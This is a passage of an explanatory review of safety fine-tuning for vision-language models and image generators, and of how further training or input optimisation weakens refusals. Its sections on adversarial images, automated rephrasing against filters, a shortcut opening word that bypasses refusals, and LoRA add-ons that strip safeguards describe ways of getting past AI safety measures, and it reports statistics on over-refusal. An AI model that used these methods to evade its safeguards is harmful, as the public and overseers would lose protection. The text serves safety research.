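# Safety fine-tuning of vision-language and image generation models, and how later optimisation can undo it

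## What is safety fine-tuning, and what can undo it?

Safety fine-tuning is extra training that makes an existing AI model refuse harmful requests or avoid producing harmful content. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers apply it to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, and to image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions. They may want a vision-language model to refuse to help with a forged document, for example, or an image generator to avoid producing nudity or gore.

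Optimisation put these behaviours into the weights, and further optimisation can remove or bypass them. One way is to train the weights on new data. Someone who has the weights can also leave them unchanged and adjust the pixels of an input image until the model complies. Someone with only an account on a public service can keep rewording a request, by hand or with a program, until the system answers. Which of these methods works, and how difficult it is, depends a good deal on where the safeguard sits in the system.

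### A request to a vision-language model

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an identity card and asks how to change the date of birth so that the card passes a check. A typical vision-language model has three components: a visual encoder, a projection layer and a language model (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, 2024). The encoder divides the photograph into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch shows. The projection layer converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for its own tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba's Qwen team, the projection layer is a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The visual tokens then join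 the words of the question in the language model's context, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL.

From there the language model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It generates a refusal the same way, with no separate component for refusing, because safety fine-tuning has made the refusal more probable than the helpful answer.

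This design lets an attacker change the input in tiny steps, which a text-only model does not allow because words are discrete. Pixel values vary almost continuously, and every step from pixel to answer is differentiable, so anyone who holds the weights can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the probability of a chosen answer. These rates of change are the model's gradients.

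The components also have separate training histories. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes how LLaVA-1.5, an open model that recurs in safety research, connects an existing image encoder, CLIP, directly to a large language model. Zong and colleagues note that the language model has usually had its safety training before developers attach the encoder. That safety training used text. The training after attachment can be extensive. The Qwen team first trained only Qwen3-VL's projection layer, on about 67 billion tokens, and then unfroze all three components for roughly a trillion more, so any weight in the language model could change. These stages are less distinct in newer families. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 trained natively on interleaved text, images and video.

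### A request to an image generator

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that current open generators still broadly follow. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A denoising network starts from random noise and removes it gradually, using these vectors at each step. The network works on a latent, a compressed representation of a picture, and an image decoder then converts the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

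Training such a network takes captioned pictures and one loss, the quantity that training drives down:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Training adds known noise ε to the latent of a picture, which gives z_t, where t records how far the noising has gone. The network, with weights θ, receives z_t, t and the encoded caption τ(y), and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over many pictures. Many newer generators use flow matching instead. In the version described in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the network predicts the direction of the straight line from the noise to the picture, and the loss is again a squared error. Both methods can train the network on any captioned picture, including one of something the developer wanted to withhold.

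The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent image generator. The decoder turns a 64 by 64 latent grid into a picture 1,024 pixels square, a compression of 16 along each side. The full model takes 40 denoising steps, and a distilled version takes four. The text encoder is Qwen3-VL with its weights frozen. The denoising network receives Qwen3-VL's internal vectors and never its written reply, so the encoder's own refusals have no obvious way to stop a picture. An image generator on its own also can't refuse in writing, so if it has been trained not to produce something, the user gets a different picture instead.

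### Where the safeguards sit

Developers can intervene before training, in the weights, or around the finished model. Before training, they filter the data. The Qwen team ran eight filters over the images for the first stage of Qwen-Image-2.0's training, including one that removes "not safe for work" material, the usual label for sexual or disturbing content. Filtering makes the model less likely to learn to draw such content, but probably does not rule it out, because classifiers miss some of it and a generator can combine elements it learned from harmless pictures.

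Reports on image generators often describe a "supervised fine-tuning" stage that has little to do with safety. In Qwen-Image-2.0, this stage runs for about 10,000 steps and aims to improve the aesthetic quality of the images. The later reinforcement learning stage rewards aesthetics, fidelity to the prompt, realistic portraits and accurate editing. Researchers who want to stop a generator from producing a particular kind of content mostly use a separate family of methods called concept erasure.

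Safety filters operate outside the model. The *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) divides filters for image generators into text filters, which examine the prompt, and image filters, which examine the finished picture. Text filters need little computation, but adversarial wording can evade them, and they ignore how a particular generator will interpret a prompt. Image filters assess the actual result but add computation and delay. Developers can put equivalent classifiers before and after a vision-language model.

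In the identity card example, the user could come away with nothing useful for several reasons. The model may have refused to help with forgery, in which case the same weights may still be able to produce the instructions if the wording of the request, or a small part of the weights, changes. The model may instead have given vague, wrong advice because its training data contained nothing about document security. Rewording the request would not help then, because the model lacks the ability and would have to be taught it. Or the model may have written a full and accurate answer that a separate classifier deleted. In that case the model has no protection of its own, and anyone who runs a private copy can leave the classifier out.

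A user of a hosted service may not be able to tell these cases apart. This is even harder with image generators, because a model that never learned to draw nudity and one that learned to avoid it can both return a clothed figure.

### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer collects pairs of a request and a model answer, and adjusts the weights to make each answer more probable, token by token. Training maximises the sum of log P(y_t | x, y_<t), where x is the request (with its image, if it has one), y_t is the next token of the desired answer and y_<t is everything in the answer before it. For safety, the developer includes harmful requests whose desired answer is a refusal. The developer must also include harmless requests with helpful answers, or the model may learn to refuse too much.

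Preference training uses two answers to each request, one better than the other. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer and then trains the main model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss could pursue the same objective without the separate reward model:

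$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho_w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}, \quad \rho_l = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer, say a refusal, and y_l is the rejected one, say the forgery instructions. π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, given the request, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage began. The ratio ρ_w is therefore how much more probable the refusal has become since then, and ρ_l is the same for the instructions. The function σ converts β times the difference between their logarithms into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as ρ_w increases relative to ρ_l. The constant β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

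In this example, β is 0.1. At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, so their logarithms are 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the refusal about 7 times more probable (a logarithm of 2) and the instructions about 20 times less probable (a logarithm of −3). The difference between the logarithms is 5, which β reduces to 0.5, so σ gives 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. Rafailov and colleagues point out that each pair's effect on the weights depends on how wrongly the model still ranks it, so the effect weakens as the ranking improves. By then the instructions are improbable but still possible. Neither this loss nor the supervised one contains a term for removing what the model knows, which is one reason to expect that refusals could be fragile.

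The same loss works on image generators if denoising errors replace the probabilities. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), on a 7-billion-parameter generator from another Alibaba team, credits this stage with improving harmlessness, among other things. This claim deserves some caution because automatic scores for visual appeal and fit to the prompt largely determined the choice of training pairs, and the evaluation covers text rendering and general generation but not safety.

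LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way of making any of this training cheap. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original weight matrix W₀ untouched and train two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. Where a layer used to compute W₀x from its input x, it now computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 8 for that matrix trains only 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file that a fine-tuning run produces from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The user can add BA to the original weights permanently or subtract it later. Developers can use LoRA to install refusals, and other people can use it to train a small add-on that removes them and share that add-on as a separate file.

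### Who can optimise what

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms for access to a model. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its weights and gradients. Black-box access means only being able to send queries and see the results. Grey-box access means partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

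Further training changes a model's weights. The developer can do this, and so can anyone who downloads an open model such as Qwen3-VL or Ovis-Image. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, where the customer uploads examples and the company runs the training without showing the customer the weights. The company can inspect the data and test the resulting model, which the developer of an open model can't do when someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy.

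White-box input optimisation changes the input while leaving the model's weights fixed. To make an adversarial image, an attacker uses the model's gradients to find pixels that make a forbidden answer more probable, often within a limit that keeps the change hard to notice. Anyone who downloads an open model can do this, but they could also just retrain it, so the attack matters most when the target is somebody else's system. Attackers then build the image on a model they hold and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. They may not need the whole target model, because many developers start from encoders that anyone can download, and Li and colleagues stress that attacking the visual encoder alone can be enough to mislead everything downstream.

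Automated search against a deployed service needs only black-box access, which any customer has. A program submits a prompt and uses the response, rather than gradients, to adjust the next attempt. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, observe that existing filters on image generators typically block the whole output, which gives the user an explicit allow-or-block signal. A search program receives this signal after each attempt. The service can limit the number of attempts, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts.

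Unlike input attacks, which are nearly always deliberate, further training is often done with no intent to weaken a model's safeguards. For example, a hospital may fine-tune a vision-language model on X-rays, or an illustrator may train a LoRA on her own drawings. The optimiser reduces the loss on the training data regardless of the user's intent, and if this changes weights that supported a refusal, the refusal may weaken. A deliberate attacker picks data for that purpose, so the damage would probably come faster. Findings about one case may not hold for the other, and a defence that slows down an attacker may be useless or unnecessary for the illustrator.

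### Counting failures

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's weakness by its attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge (a person, a classifier or a simple rule) decides produced content the model should have withheld. They also measure the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses because they resemble harmful ones. The XSTest question set is used for both. It has 200 unsafe questions, such as how to shoot a person, and 250 safe ones that look similar, such as how to shoot a photo.

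Zong and colleagues put these questions, without any images, to the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and to Vicuna, the language model it was built from. Vicuna failed to refuse 19 of the 200 unsafe questions, an attack success rate of 9.5 per cent, and LLaVA failed to refuse 53, or 26.5 per cent. The questions were plain requests with no tricks, and responses were judged by searching for stock refusal phrases, so a harmless non-answer could count as a successful attack. Of the 250 safe questions, Vicuna refused 65, an over-refusal rate of 26 per cent, while LLaVA refused 22, or 8.8 per cent. Visual training had made LLaVA readier to answer both safe and unsafe questions, so its lower over-refusal rate alone does not show that it is better behaved.

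## How are vision-language models trained to refuse?

Zong and colleagues built the VLGuard dataset to restore the refusals that LLaVA-1.5 had lost during visual training. The models they tested in 2024 are now old, but researchers still use VLGuard as a baseline, and its small size makes it fairly clear what a model could learn from it.

### VLGuard

The training set contains 2,000 images from existing collections, such as hateful memes, problematic advertisements and photographs that reveal private information. They cover four kinds of harm: privacy violations, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. Of these, 977 are harmful in themselves, and each comes with one instruction and an answer that explains what is wrong with the image. The other 1,023 are safe, and each comes with a safe instruction paired with a helpful answer and an unsafe instruction paired with a refusal. A photograph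 of a parked car, for instance, might come with a question about its colour and another about how to break into it. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, wrote the roughly 3,000 pairs of instructions and answers.

If every refusal in training came with a disturbing picture, the model could learn to react to the picture alone. Using each safe image twice, once with a helpful answer and once with a refusal, means the model has to use the instruction to tell the two cases apart. It still does not have to rely on the instruction's meaning, because the two instructions may also differ in ways unrelated to harm.

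Zong and colleagues trained models on VLGuard in two ways. In post-hoc training, they trained a finished model further on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples from the model's original training data. This took less than an hour on two data-centre GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. In mixed training, they added VLGuard to the original data, making up about 0.3 per cent of the mixture, and reran the model's visual instruction training. Anyone who has a finished model can use the post-hoc method, while mixed training requires the original data and enough computing power for a full run.

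The table gives the percentage of requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered before and after training. In FigStep, the harmful request is written inside an image, which is sent with a harmless typed instruction. AdvBench is a set of harmful text requests, and here each one has an added instruction that pushes the model to comply.

| Requests | Original model | Post-hoc training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
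| Unsafe instruction, safe image (VLGuard) | 87.46 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Unsafe image (VLGuard) | 72.62 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| FigStep | 90.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AdvBench with added instruction | 78.27 | 13.08 | 10.58 |
| Unsafe questions (XSTest) | 26.50 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Harmless questions (XSTest) | 91.20 | 80.80 | 82.40 |

Mixed training did slightly better on the text tests, but the two methods performed so similarly that the choice probably depends on whether the developer still has the original data. Both methods increased over-refusal on XSTest's harmless questions, from 8.8 per cent to 19.2 per cent after post-hoc training and to 17.6 per cent after mixed training. Both rates are still below Vicuna's 26 per cent.

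Zong and colleagues made the test set for the first two rows in the same way as the training set, with the same image collections and GPT-4V as the writer, so low rates there are the least surprising. The FigStep result is stronger evidence because other researchers built that test. The automatic scores again depended on stock refusal phrases, so Zong and colleagues also asked three people to compare responses from before and after training without knowing which model had written them. These evaluators preferred the post-hoc model 93 per cent of the time for unsafe instructions about safe images and 55 per cent of the time, close to no preference, for safe instructions. This comparison used only 30 examples of each kind.

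Two ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time, help explain why the method worked. In one, Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with an existing text-only safety dataset and kept the 5,000 ordinary examples. The model then resisted the AdvBench attack slightly better than it had with VLGuard, answering 8.9 per cent of the requests. But it still answered 87 per cent of the FigStep requests and 85.13 per cent of the unsafe instructions about safe images. The second figure is more surprising because those instructions are ordinary typed text. The model had learned to refuse typed requests on their own, but it seldom refused them when they came with an image.

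The other ablation kept VLGuard and left out the 5,000 ordinary examples. The share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered fell from 91.2 per cent to 41.6 per cent. About two-thirds of VLGuard's pairs end in a refusal or a warning, so a model trained only on VLGuard learns refusal as the usual response. The model's average score on the vision-language helpfulness tests barely moved, from 61.42 to 61.57, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the increase in refusals. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples raised the answer rate to about 81 per cent, whether the examples included images or were pure text.

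Zong and colleagues also removed every privacy-related example from a smaller version of the training set, but the resulting model still refused all the privacy-related images in the test. They take this as a sign that the training generalises to kinds of harm it did not cover. That may well be true, but a model that had become more likely to refuse in general would have produced the same result.

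### Preferences and reasoning

VLGuard gives a model one correct answer to each instruction. Preference data, which ranks two answers, can express finer distinctions than "refuse" or "comply". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *SPA-VL*, a preference dataset of 100,788 examples, 93,258 of them for training. Each example consists of an image, a question, a chosen response and a rejected response.

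The researchers built the dataset automatically. They searched a large public image collection with keywords for 53 narrow types of harm, and a Gemini model wrote an easy question about each picture. A second Gemini model turned this into a harder question and a provocative statement. Twelve vision-language models supplied responses. For each question, the researchers picked two responses from models with different safety ratings, and GPT-4V chose the better one based on both harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, because such judges can favour whichever response comes first.

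A safety classifier rated 11.7 per cent of the chosen responses as unsafe, against 42.23 per cent of the rejected ones. Since most of the rejected responses were not rated unsafe, many pairs presumably teach the model to prefer the more useful of two acceptable answers. But about one pair in nine rewards a response that was rated unsafe, perhaps only because the alternative was worse. The chosen responses are also longer, at 626 characters or words against 519 by the dataset's own length measure.

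Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the data, once with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and once with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They report substantial gains in harmlessness and helpfulness, and found that more data, more varied responses and more types of question all helped. In one example, the models were asked for a degrading way to mark someone's 28th birthday. The original model suggested one, the DPO model declined in a few sentences, and the PPO model declined and then proposed several kinder ways to celebrate. Part of the evaluation relied on GPT-4V, which had also chosen the preferred responses. A model that had learned GPT-4V's preferences would score well on that part even where people disagreed with them, so the results on outside tests such as AdvBench deserve more weight.

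The PPO model's response is what *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for over-refusal in vision-language models, calls "safe completion", where the model gives whatever help it safely can. The benchmark treats this as a separate category from compliance and bare refusal. If a user asks for a description of a picture that contains something harmful, the model can describe the picture without repeating the harmful part. A model cannot learn to do this from a dataset that pairs every unsafe input with an apology.

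Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, examined what those apologies do to newer models. They used MSSBench, a test that pairs the same harmless question with different harmless pictures, so that any danger comes only from the combination. For example, a model asked how to light a barbecue should help if the photograph shows a garden, but give a warning if it shows a closed tent.

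InternVL2.5-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, responded appropriately in 99.67 per cent of the safe situations but only 3 per cent of the unsafe ones, because it nearly always helped. Post-hoc training on VLGuard raised its score in the unsafe situations to 60.33 per cent but lowered its score in the safe ones to 63.33 per cent. When Ding and colleagues replaced the pictures in the safe situations with a blank white image, the trained model refused 48.65 per cent of the requests, so it can hardly have been recognising danger in the pictures.

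Ding and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution about visual input. Their results for Qwen2-VL-7B fit that explanation, since it refused 42.15 per cent of the harmless instructions with a white image and 17.62 per cent with no image. The explanation fits InternVL2.5 less well, because it refused 37.95 per cent with no image. The older LLaVA-1.5-13B was affected much less, and its score in safe situations fell only from 99.67 to 95.33 per cent. Ding and colleagues also appear to have used VLGuard's pairs without the 5,000 ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues recommend. In their later comparison, adding ordinary examples reduced over-refusal but did not improve the model's general ability.

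They then kept VLGuard's images and instructions but used a larger InternVL model to replace each refusal with a short analysis of why the request was unsafe, followed by a safe response. InternVL2.5-8B trained on these answers scored 88.33 per cent in the safe situations and 35.44 per cent in the unsafe ones. Changing only the answers recovered most of the lost helpfulness, but the model now missed more of the unsafe situations.

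Ding and colleagues concluded that models needed harder inputs as well, so they built the Multi-Image Safety dataset, or MIS. Each example pairs a text request with two images, and the harm depends on how the three fit together. Pictures of a camera and a bedroom are each harmless, but a request to put the camera in the bedroom may amount to covert surveillance. Language models wrote harmful requests involving two objects, replaced the objects' names with references to the images, and softened the wording. An image generator drew the objects, and human experts and GPT-4o filtered the results. The training set has 4,000 examples, whose answers describe the images, work out the combined intent, and then respond safely. Ding and colleagues added 500 ordinary questions and called the full training mixture MIRage.

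The test set has 1,675 easy cases, in which at least one of the two images contains something openly harmful, and 510 hard cases, in which neither does. The original InternVL2.5-8B gave unsafe responses in 80.12 per cent of the easy cases and 84.51 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-4o, a much larger model that had already had safety training, did so in 46.21 and 65.29 per cent. After MIRage training, InternVL2.5-8B's rates fell to 0.24 and 0.20 per cent, and almost all the model's safe responses contained reasoning about the images.

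Every case in the MIS test is harmful, so a model that warned the user every time would get a perfect score, which makes these last figures less impressive than they look. On MSSBench, which includes safe cases, the MIRage model responded appropriately in 40 per cent of the unsafe situations, up from 3 per cent, and in 87.67 per cent of the safe ones, down from 99.67. General ability did not suffer, as the average over five benchmarks rose from 60.47 to 61.30 per cent, but the drop in safe situations contradicts Ding and colleagues' description of their method as free of trade-offs. The MIRage model also did only slightly better than the model trained on VLGuard's images with rewritten answers, so the reasoning in the answers may account for more of the gain than the pairs of images do.

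Later methods train this reasoning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to the same request and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. *SafeGRPO* (2025) scores responses with fixed rules, which check that the response has the required structure, that the model has labelled the safety of the input correctly and that its final behaviour fits the label. This method needs no model of human preferences, but its training data must have separate safety labels for the image and the text. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) uses a reward model to mark each sampled response as safe or unsafe. If a response is unsafe, the model writes a reflection and a corrected answer before the example counts towards training. In both methods, the model learns from its own attempts instead of copying another model's answers.

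### What the refusals respond to

VLGuard's paired instructions stop a model from relying on the picture alone, but the model can still rely on the wording. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, starting with a count of the words that open VLGuard's instructions. One question word opens more than 80 per cent of the safe instructions, and another common opening word appears only in the unsafe ones. Neither word has anything to do with harm, but a model could reduce its training loss by treating the first as a sign to answer and the second as a sign to refuse.

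To find out whether LLaVA-1.5-7B had learned this, they rephrased VLGuard's unsafe requests so that each began with the word from the safe instructions but kept its harmful meaning. This needs only black-box access. The model with mixed training had complied with 0.23 per cent of the original requests. It complied with about 25 to 29 per cent (the paper gives both figures) when each request was rephrased once, and with at least one of three rephrased versions for 54.98 per cent of requests. The rate approached 90 per cent as the number of attempts grew. Rephrased requests without the word mostly failed, so neither the rewording nor the repeated attempts can explain the result.

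When Chen and colleagues hid the word from the model, the probability of a refusal rose sharply, which is further evidence that the model was relying on the word. They also tried a 20-token suffix that they had optimised with gradients from the original LLaVA. With three attempts, it broke the model with mixed training in only 5.54 per cent of cases. This result does not show that optimised attacks are weak in general, because the suffix was optimised on different weights from those it was used to attack.

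Still, the name "safety mirage" is a slight exaggeration. The untuned LLaVA complied with 90.27 per cent of the requests under the same three-attempt attack, so the training had removed a good part of the risk even against an attacker who knew its weakness. The scoring may also overstate the attack's success, because an automatic judge counted a response as unsafe if it was related to the unsafe request, even if it gave no dangerous help.

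The evidence from harmless requests is harder to dispute. Chen and colleagues made the opposite change, rephrasing safe requests to begin with the word from the unsafe instructions. This one change raised the over-refusal rate from 4.48 to 91.76 per cent in the model with mixed training and from 2.69 to 90.83 per cent in the post-hoc model. The original LLaVA stayed at 0.36 per cent, so the word had no such effect before the safety training. If refusals depend partly on an irrelevant word, a model will refuse harmless requests that contain it and answer some harmful ones that don't, which helps to explain why over-refusal and successful attacks can occur in the same model.

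Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning as a remedy. Unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained model, and it needs no refusals as examples, so there is no label for an opening word to become associated with. One of their two methods, representation misdirection for unlearning or RMU, minimises this loss on unsafe material:

$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v \rVert^2\big]$$

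Here x is an unsafe request together with a harmful answer, M_θ(x) is the model's internal representation of it at a chosen layer, v is a random vector and c sets its size. Training pushes the representation of unsafe material towards this meaningless vector, while a second loss, on ordinary examples, preserves the model's normal behaviour. The other method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), resembles DPO without the preferred answer. It moves the model away from the predictions that a frozen copy makes on unsafe inputs, without specifying what the model should produce instead.

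The three-attempt attack succeeded in 10.18 per cent of cases after RMU and 12.92 per cent after NPO. Over-refusal under the matching one-word change was 7.56 and 11.69 per cent respectively, compared with more than 90 per cent for the models with ordinary safety fine-tuning. Accuracy on general visual questions fell by one or two points.

These models, however, often avoid harmful answers by giving irrelevant ones instead of refusing. When Chen and colleagues sorted the responses to VLGuard's original unsafe requests, they found that the RMU model had refused only 4.75 per cent of the requests and given irrelevant answers to 93.96 per cent. The NPO model's responses were split about evenly between refusals and irrelevant answers. An irrelevant answer keeps the harmful content from the user, but the user doesn't learn that the model has declined or why, and someone with a legitimate question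 may think the model is broken. Irrelevant answers also don't prove that the model has lost the harmful knowledge.

### Refusals when the answer is a location

Requests with the same intent can differ in the form of answer they ask for, as well as in their wording. Many vision-language models now perform visual grounding, which means they locate something in an image and return a point or the coordinates of a box around it. A program that operates a computer can then click on that location, and a robot can move towards it.

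Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models still refuse when the answer is a location. They assembled 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Each pair shares the same image, question and intent, but one request asks for an answer in words and the other for a point or box. The pairs come from three existing benchmarks: VLSU, which covers direct harm; BBQ-V, where any answer would rest on a social stereotype; and Asimov-2.0, which covers physical danger around robots.

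All five models that Shayegani and colleagues tested refused harmful requests less often when asked to locate something in an image (a grounding request) than when asked a question, and this held on all three benchmarks. On VLSU, the average refusal rate was 62.9 per cent for questions and 19.4 per cent for grounding requests. Qwen3-VL-8B had one of the larger gaps, with rates of 78.0 and 9.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap on VLSU, at 93.6 and 74.1 per cent, but on the other two benchmarks it too refused grounding requests less than half as often as questions. If anything, the scoring overstated refusals, because an empty answer or a box around something clearly irrelevant counted as one. The judge was Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the five models tested.

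Shayegani and colleagues tested whether the models simply lacked a way to refuse, since a list of coordinates has no obvious place for a refusal. They told the models in the system prompt that they could return a fixed dummy box instead. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmful grounding requests on VLSU rose to 39.5 per cent, still about half its original refusal rate for questions. Its refusals of harmless questions rose from 0 to 43.7 per cent.

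Methods that rely on safety reasoning may fail because a model's final answer does not always follow its reasoning. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers. On BBQ-V, that reasoning supported refusal in 64.5 per cent of cases, but the final answer still marked a target with a box in more than 99 per cent, so correct reasoning about harm had almost no effect on the answer.

Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on a small mixture with about 120 refusals, most of them in grounding form. To limit over-refusal, they added harmless requests paired with the model's own correct answers. They also included 1,548 ordinary grounding examples to preserve its ability to locate things. On VLSU, refusals of harmful grounding requests rose from 9.7 to 96.5 per cent, and refusals of the matching questions rose from 78.0 to 92.9 per cent. Grounding refusals rose from 15.0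 to 92.8 per cent on BBQ-V, and from 4.9 to 68.9 per cent on Asimov-2.0, which tests a type of harm that the training did not cover. The model's accuracy on ordinary pointing tasks stayed at about 65 per cent.

They also trained versions with safety data in only one of the two forms. The table gives the percentage of requests each version refused. The first two columns are for harmful requests from VLSU, and the last is for MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

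| Form of the safety data | Harmful grounding requests | Harmful questions | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7 | 78.0 | 15.3 |
| Both forms | 96.5 | 92.9 | 24.7 |
| Questions only | 1.8 | 86.5 | 27.3 |
| Grounding only | 94.2 | 95.6 | 55.0 |

Safety data in question form made the model more likely to refuse questions but even less likely to refuse grounding requests. This resembles the earlier LLaVA result, where text-only safety data barely affected requests that came with an image. Grounding data, however, improved refusals in both forms. The comparison is imperfect because the question-only version had just 20 refusals to learn from, while the grounding-only version had 100. But those 20 were enough to improve refusals of questions, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the failure on grounding.

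The last column suggests that a model also has to learn when not to refuse separately for each form. The grounding-only version, which was trained without harmless questions chosen because they resemble harmful ones, refused 55 per cent of the MOSSBench requests. Even the full mixture raised over-refusal by more than nine points, though this is modest compared with earlier methods. Shayegani and colleagues cite a result from *SafeGRPO* in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning version of the model, refused 21 per cent of the same harmless requests before training on VLGuard and 95 per cent afterwards.

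## Does further training undo a vision-language model's refusals?

Training Vicuna to discuss pictures unintentionally weakened its refusals. The resulting model, LLaVA-1.5, answered many more of XSTest's unsafe questions than Vicuna did. Zong and colleagues asked these questions without images, so the increase must come from changes to the language model's weights.

### Losing refusals by accident

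One possible cause was harmful material in the training data. Zong and colleagues ran LLaVA's data through Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, which flagged 247 examples, including explicit sexual material, insults directed at religions and prompts written to defeat refusals. These made up well under 0.1 per cent of the data, though the classifier probably missed some harmful examples. They then retrained the model without the flagged examples. They also compared full fine-tuning, which updates all the language model's weights, with LoRA.

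The table gives the percentage of harmful typed requests that each model answered.

| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with added instruction | Unsafe questions (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.50 |
| LLaVA-7B, full fine-tuning | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.50 |
| LLaVA-7B, LoRA | 10.62 | 82.31 | 31.00 |
| LLaVA-7B, full, flagged data removed | 5.77 | 73.27 | 22.50 |
| LLaVA-7B, LoRA, flagged data removed | 5.96 | 75.96 | 21.50 |
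| Vicuna-13B | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.50 |
| LLaVA-13B, full fine-tuning | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.00 |
| LLaVA-13B, full, flagged data removed | 1.73 | 63.46 | 6.50 |

The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA answered 34 more of XSTest's 200 unsafe questions than Vicuna did, and removing the flagged examples prevented only 8 of these extra answers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, removing them prevented 7 of the 9 extra answers, but reversed less than half of the increase on AdvBench with the added instruction. The 7-billion-parameter model trained without them also answered fewer of XSTest's harmless questions (83.06 per cent, down from 91.2), so some of its improvement may come from a general reluctance to answer.

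Before the cleaning, the LoRA versions failed more often than the fully fine-tuned ones on all three tests and at both model sizes, even though LoRA changes fewer parameters. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more effectively from small amounts of data and so absorbs a few harmful examples more easily. The 7-billion-parameter results fit this explanation, since the two versions performed about equally once the flagged examples were removed. The larger model's results fit less well, because its LoRA version still answered 10.5 per cent of the unsafe XSTest questions after the cleaning, compared with 6.5 per cent for the fully fine-tuned version.

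Like LLaVA, MiniGPT-v2 lost some of its original language model's refusals. It answered 19.04 per cent of the plain AdvBench requests, while Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model it started from, answered none.

These language models had learned to refuse from text, so their refusals might have been unusually easy to lose during visual training. Wang, Che and colleagues tested a model whose safety training included images (*Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, 2025). They trained an early version of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and SPA-VL, then used LoRA to fine-tune it on six ordinary tasks in turn, including driving scenes, image captions, science questions and reading text in photographs.

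Before training on these tasks, the model gave unsafe responses to an average of 2.86 per cent of harmful inputs across three tests, compared with 42.56 per cent afterwards. For unsafe instructions about safe images, the rate rose from 0.18 to 76.88 per cent. When harmful examples made up 0.1 per cent of the new training data, the average reached 58.22 per cent.

This is the clearest evidence that ordinary training can undo refusals of requests with images, but the size of the effect may not carry over to a finished product. Wang and colleagues started from a version of LLaVA that had not yet learned to follow visual instructions and scored close to zero on several of the six tasks, so training had to change it a good deal. A hospital that adapts a capable model to its own X-rays may need much smaller changes.

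### Training on one kind of harm

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tested whether training a model on harmful data about one subject also damages its behaviour on others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They trained Gemma3-4B, an open vision-language model from Google with 4 billion parameters, on 1,500 examples. Each example combined a photograph of a face with a leading question and an answer based on a racial stereotype. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects.

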